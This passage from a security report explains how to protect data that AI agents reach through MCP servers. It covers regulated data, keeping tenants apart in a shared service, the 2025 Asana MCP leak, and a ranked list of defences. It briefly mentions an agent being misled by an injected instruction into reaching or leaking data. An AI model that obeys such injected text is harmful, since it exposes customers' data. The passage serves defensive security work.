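The guidance's general rule is stricter. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Taken literally, this would rule out an assistant that reads customer records. But the guidance also explains how to approve high-stakes actions and protect privileged credentials, so it is probably meant to cover some organisations that go further. A company that does so should be able to justify each exception. It should first consider simplifying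 or dropping a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent, as the guidance suggests.

### When the data is regulated

Some data comes with legal or contractual duties. HIPAA, a US law, protects health information, and PCI DSS is a security standard for companies that handle payment cards. Errico and colleagues warn that such rules may prohibit a company from sending certain data to an AI system at all, so the company must decide which data may reach the model before it connects a server. Requiring a login isn't enough, because an authorised call can still send data that the model should never receive.

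Ideally, the server leaves out the prohibited data. The support assistant rarely needs a full card number, so the database tool can return only the last four digits. Errico and colleagues also recommend filters that find and mask personal data. Filters are useful for text such as ticket 512, where a customer may type her card number anywhere, but they can miss a number written in an unusual way. If a tool can't do its job without exposing prohibited data, the company has to switch it off.

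After this decision, the company still needs the login and narrow access, but audit records become a higher priority because it may have to show who saw which data. Errico and colleagues recommend recording the type of sensitive data and where it appeared, but storing only a masked version of the data itself. An unmasked log would add to the regulated data that the company has to protect.

### Separating customers in a shared service

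The ticketing vendor runs one MCP server for a thousand business customers. Its first task is to keep their data separate, because a single fault could expose data from many of them. This defence ranked first in the earlier loss calculation even though leaks between customers were rare.

Suppose a bank and a furniture shop both use the service, and each has a ticket numbered 512. A bank employee opens the bank's ticket, and the server caches a copy under "512" to answer faster next time. When the shop's assistant requests the shop's ticket 512, the server returns the bank's. Both callers logged in correctly and have permission to read tickets, and nobody attacked the service.

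The server can prevent this by tying each step to a verified customer:

1. It checks the token and reads from it which company and user are calling.
2. It searches the cache under the company, the user and the ticket number together.
3. If it finds nothing, it asks the database for that company's ticket 512. The database applies the same restriction, in case the server's code omits it.
4. It stores the answer in the cache under the same three labels.
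5. It attaches the company and user to anything it saves for a later call, such as an unfinished refund.

As with the single-customer lookup, the identity has to come from the token each time and never from the model.

The Coalition for Secure AI warns that tenants' data can also mix through shared memory, sessions and stored credentials. It recommends measures including a separate encryption key for each tenant and permissions based on a user's role. Separate keys help if the server chooses the key based on the caller's token, because another tenant's record then stays unreadable even if the server fetches it by mistake. If the server chooses the key based on the record, it will decrypt the wrong company's ticket. Role permissions alone can't separate tenants, since employees of both the bank and the shop may have permission to read tickets.

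The vendor can test all this by creating two fictional customers and having each try to read the other's tickets through every tool. The test should repeat each request, because a cache fault may appear only on the second one.

### The Asana leak

Asana, which makes project management software, had a failure of this kind in 2025. Lyons reported in The Register, a technology news site, that Asana launched its MCP server on 1 May and discovered the flaw on 4 June. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* therefore puts the exposure at about a month. The server was offline from 5 to 17 June.

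Asana told customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information" to other organisations that used the server. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that no outside attack caused the incident, and that users' own permissions limited which of other organisations' projects, tasks and similar items they could have seen. The server may therefore have applied the user's permissions without reliably checking which organisation owned the data. Asana's incident report did not describe the coding error, according to Lyons, so the fault could have been in a cache, a database query or elsewhere.

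The Coalition for Secure AI says the flaw affected up to 1,000 enterprises. Asana's status updates, which IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) reproduces, give no number. The coalition's figure doesn't show that anyone viewed data from 1,000 companies.

The status updates described the outage only as maintenance on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June. That same day, Asana informed customers who had used the server, according to Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025). Asana advised them to check their logs and the output of their AI tools, and to report any data that wasn't theirs. A customer whose agents kept no logs would have had trouble following this advice.

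SANS's *NewsBites* reports that Asana also reset every connection to the server, so users had to reconnect by hand. Asana says administrators on some enterprise plans can allow or block the AI applications that connect. A customer with this control can disconnect its own agents without waiting for the provider.

After separating its customers from one another, the ticketing vendor should, second, narrow each user's and tool's access to limit what an injected instruction can reach inside one customer's account. Third, it should limit outgoing traffic so that stolen data has fewer ways out. Fourth, it should prepare for a leak with logs that identify the tenant in every call and a quick way to disconnect everyone, so that it can end the leak and tell each customer what others may have seen. It should also cap each customer's use, because one company's runaway agent could otherwise slow the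 service for everyone.

### What "local" means to the NSA and the coalition

The NSA prefers local servers for private data, which seems to conflict with the Coalition for Secure AI's warning about all-local setups. For a shared service, the coalition recommends the server hosted by the service's provider, such as GitHub's server for access to GitHub.

The coalition and the NSA use "local" differently. In the coalition's all-local pattern, the client and server run on the same computer, often a laptop. The NSA doesn't define the word, but it probably means a server that the organisation controls, which may run in its own data centre. It advises organisations to maintain servers locally and list them in a registry for internal use, and colleagues could hardly share a server that accepts connections only from one person's laptop.

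| Advice | Where the server runs | Risk it reduces | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA: prefer local for private data | Under the organisation's control | An outside operator leaks the data | The organisation makes its own mistakes |
| Coalition for Secure AI: be careful with all-local | Away from the user's computer | Malware or theft on a laptop exposes production data | The remote infrastructure has a weakness |
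| Coalition for Secure AI: use the provider's server | With the service that already holds the data | An additional company gains access | The provider mixes up its tenants |

The support company can follow all this advice at once. It should run the server for its own customer database on managed infrastructure rather than on staff laptops. The ticketing vendor already has the company's tickets, so using the vendor's server doesn't require trusting another company with them.

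The Asana case shows the weakness of the last choice, since Asana hosted the server itself. For especially sensitive tickets, the support company could run its own MCP server and fetch them through the vendor's ordinary API. This would avoid faults in the shared MCP server, but the company would have to maintain its own and would still depend on the vendor to keep customers' data separate behind the API.

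The coalition also recommends trusted execution environments, which use hardware to shield a running program from the machine's operator and other software. They make it safer to process private data in someone else's data centre. They don't correct mistakes in the program, so a shielded server could still return the bank's ticket to the furniture shop.

### The first four defences in each setting

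This order is a judgement for supervised agents that handle ordinary business data. Unattended work and regulated data change it as described above.

| Order | Company's own servers | Reason | Service with many tenants | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A login that identifies the user and the agent | Outsiders can't call the server, and later limits depend on knowing the caller | A verified customer tied to every request, cache entry and saved state | One fault could expose many companies' data |
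| 2 | An inventory of approved servers | The company can't update or restrict servers it doesn't know about | Narrow access for each user and tool | A misled agent can reach less of its own company's data |
| 3 | Narrow delegated access, checked at every call | A valid login doesn't stop a misled agent | Limits on outgoing traffic and on each tenant's use | Stolen data has fewer ways out, and one tenant can't exhaust the service |
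| 4 | Network limits in both directions | A compromised server can reach fewer systems and destinations | Logs for each tenant and a way to disconnect everyone | The provider can end a leak quickly and tell customers what it exposed |
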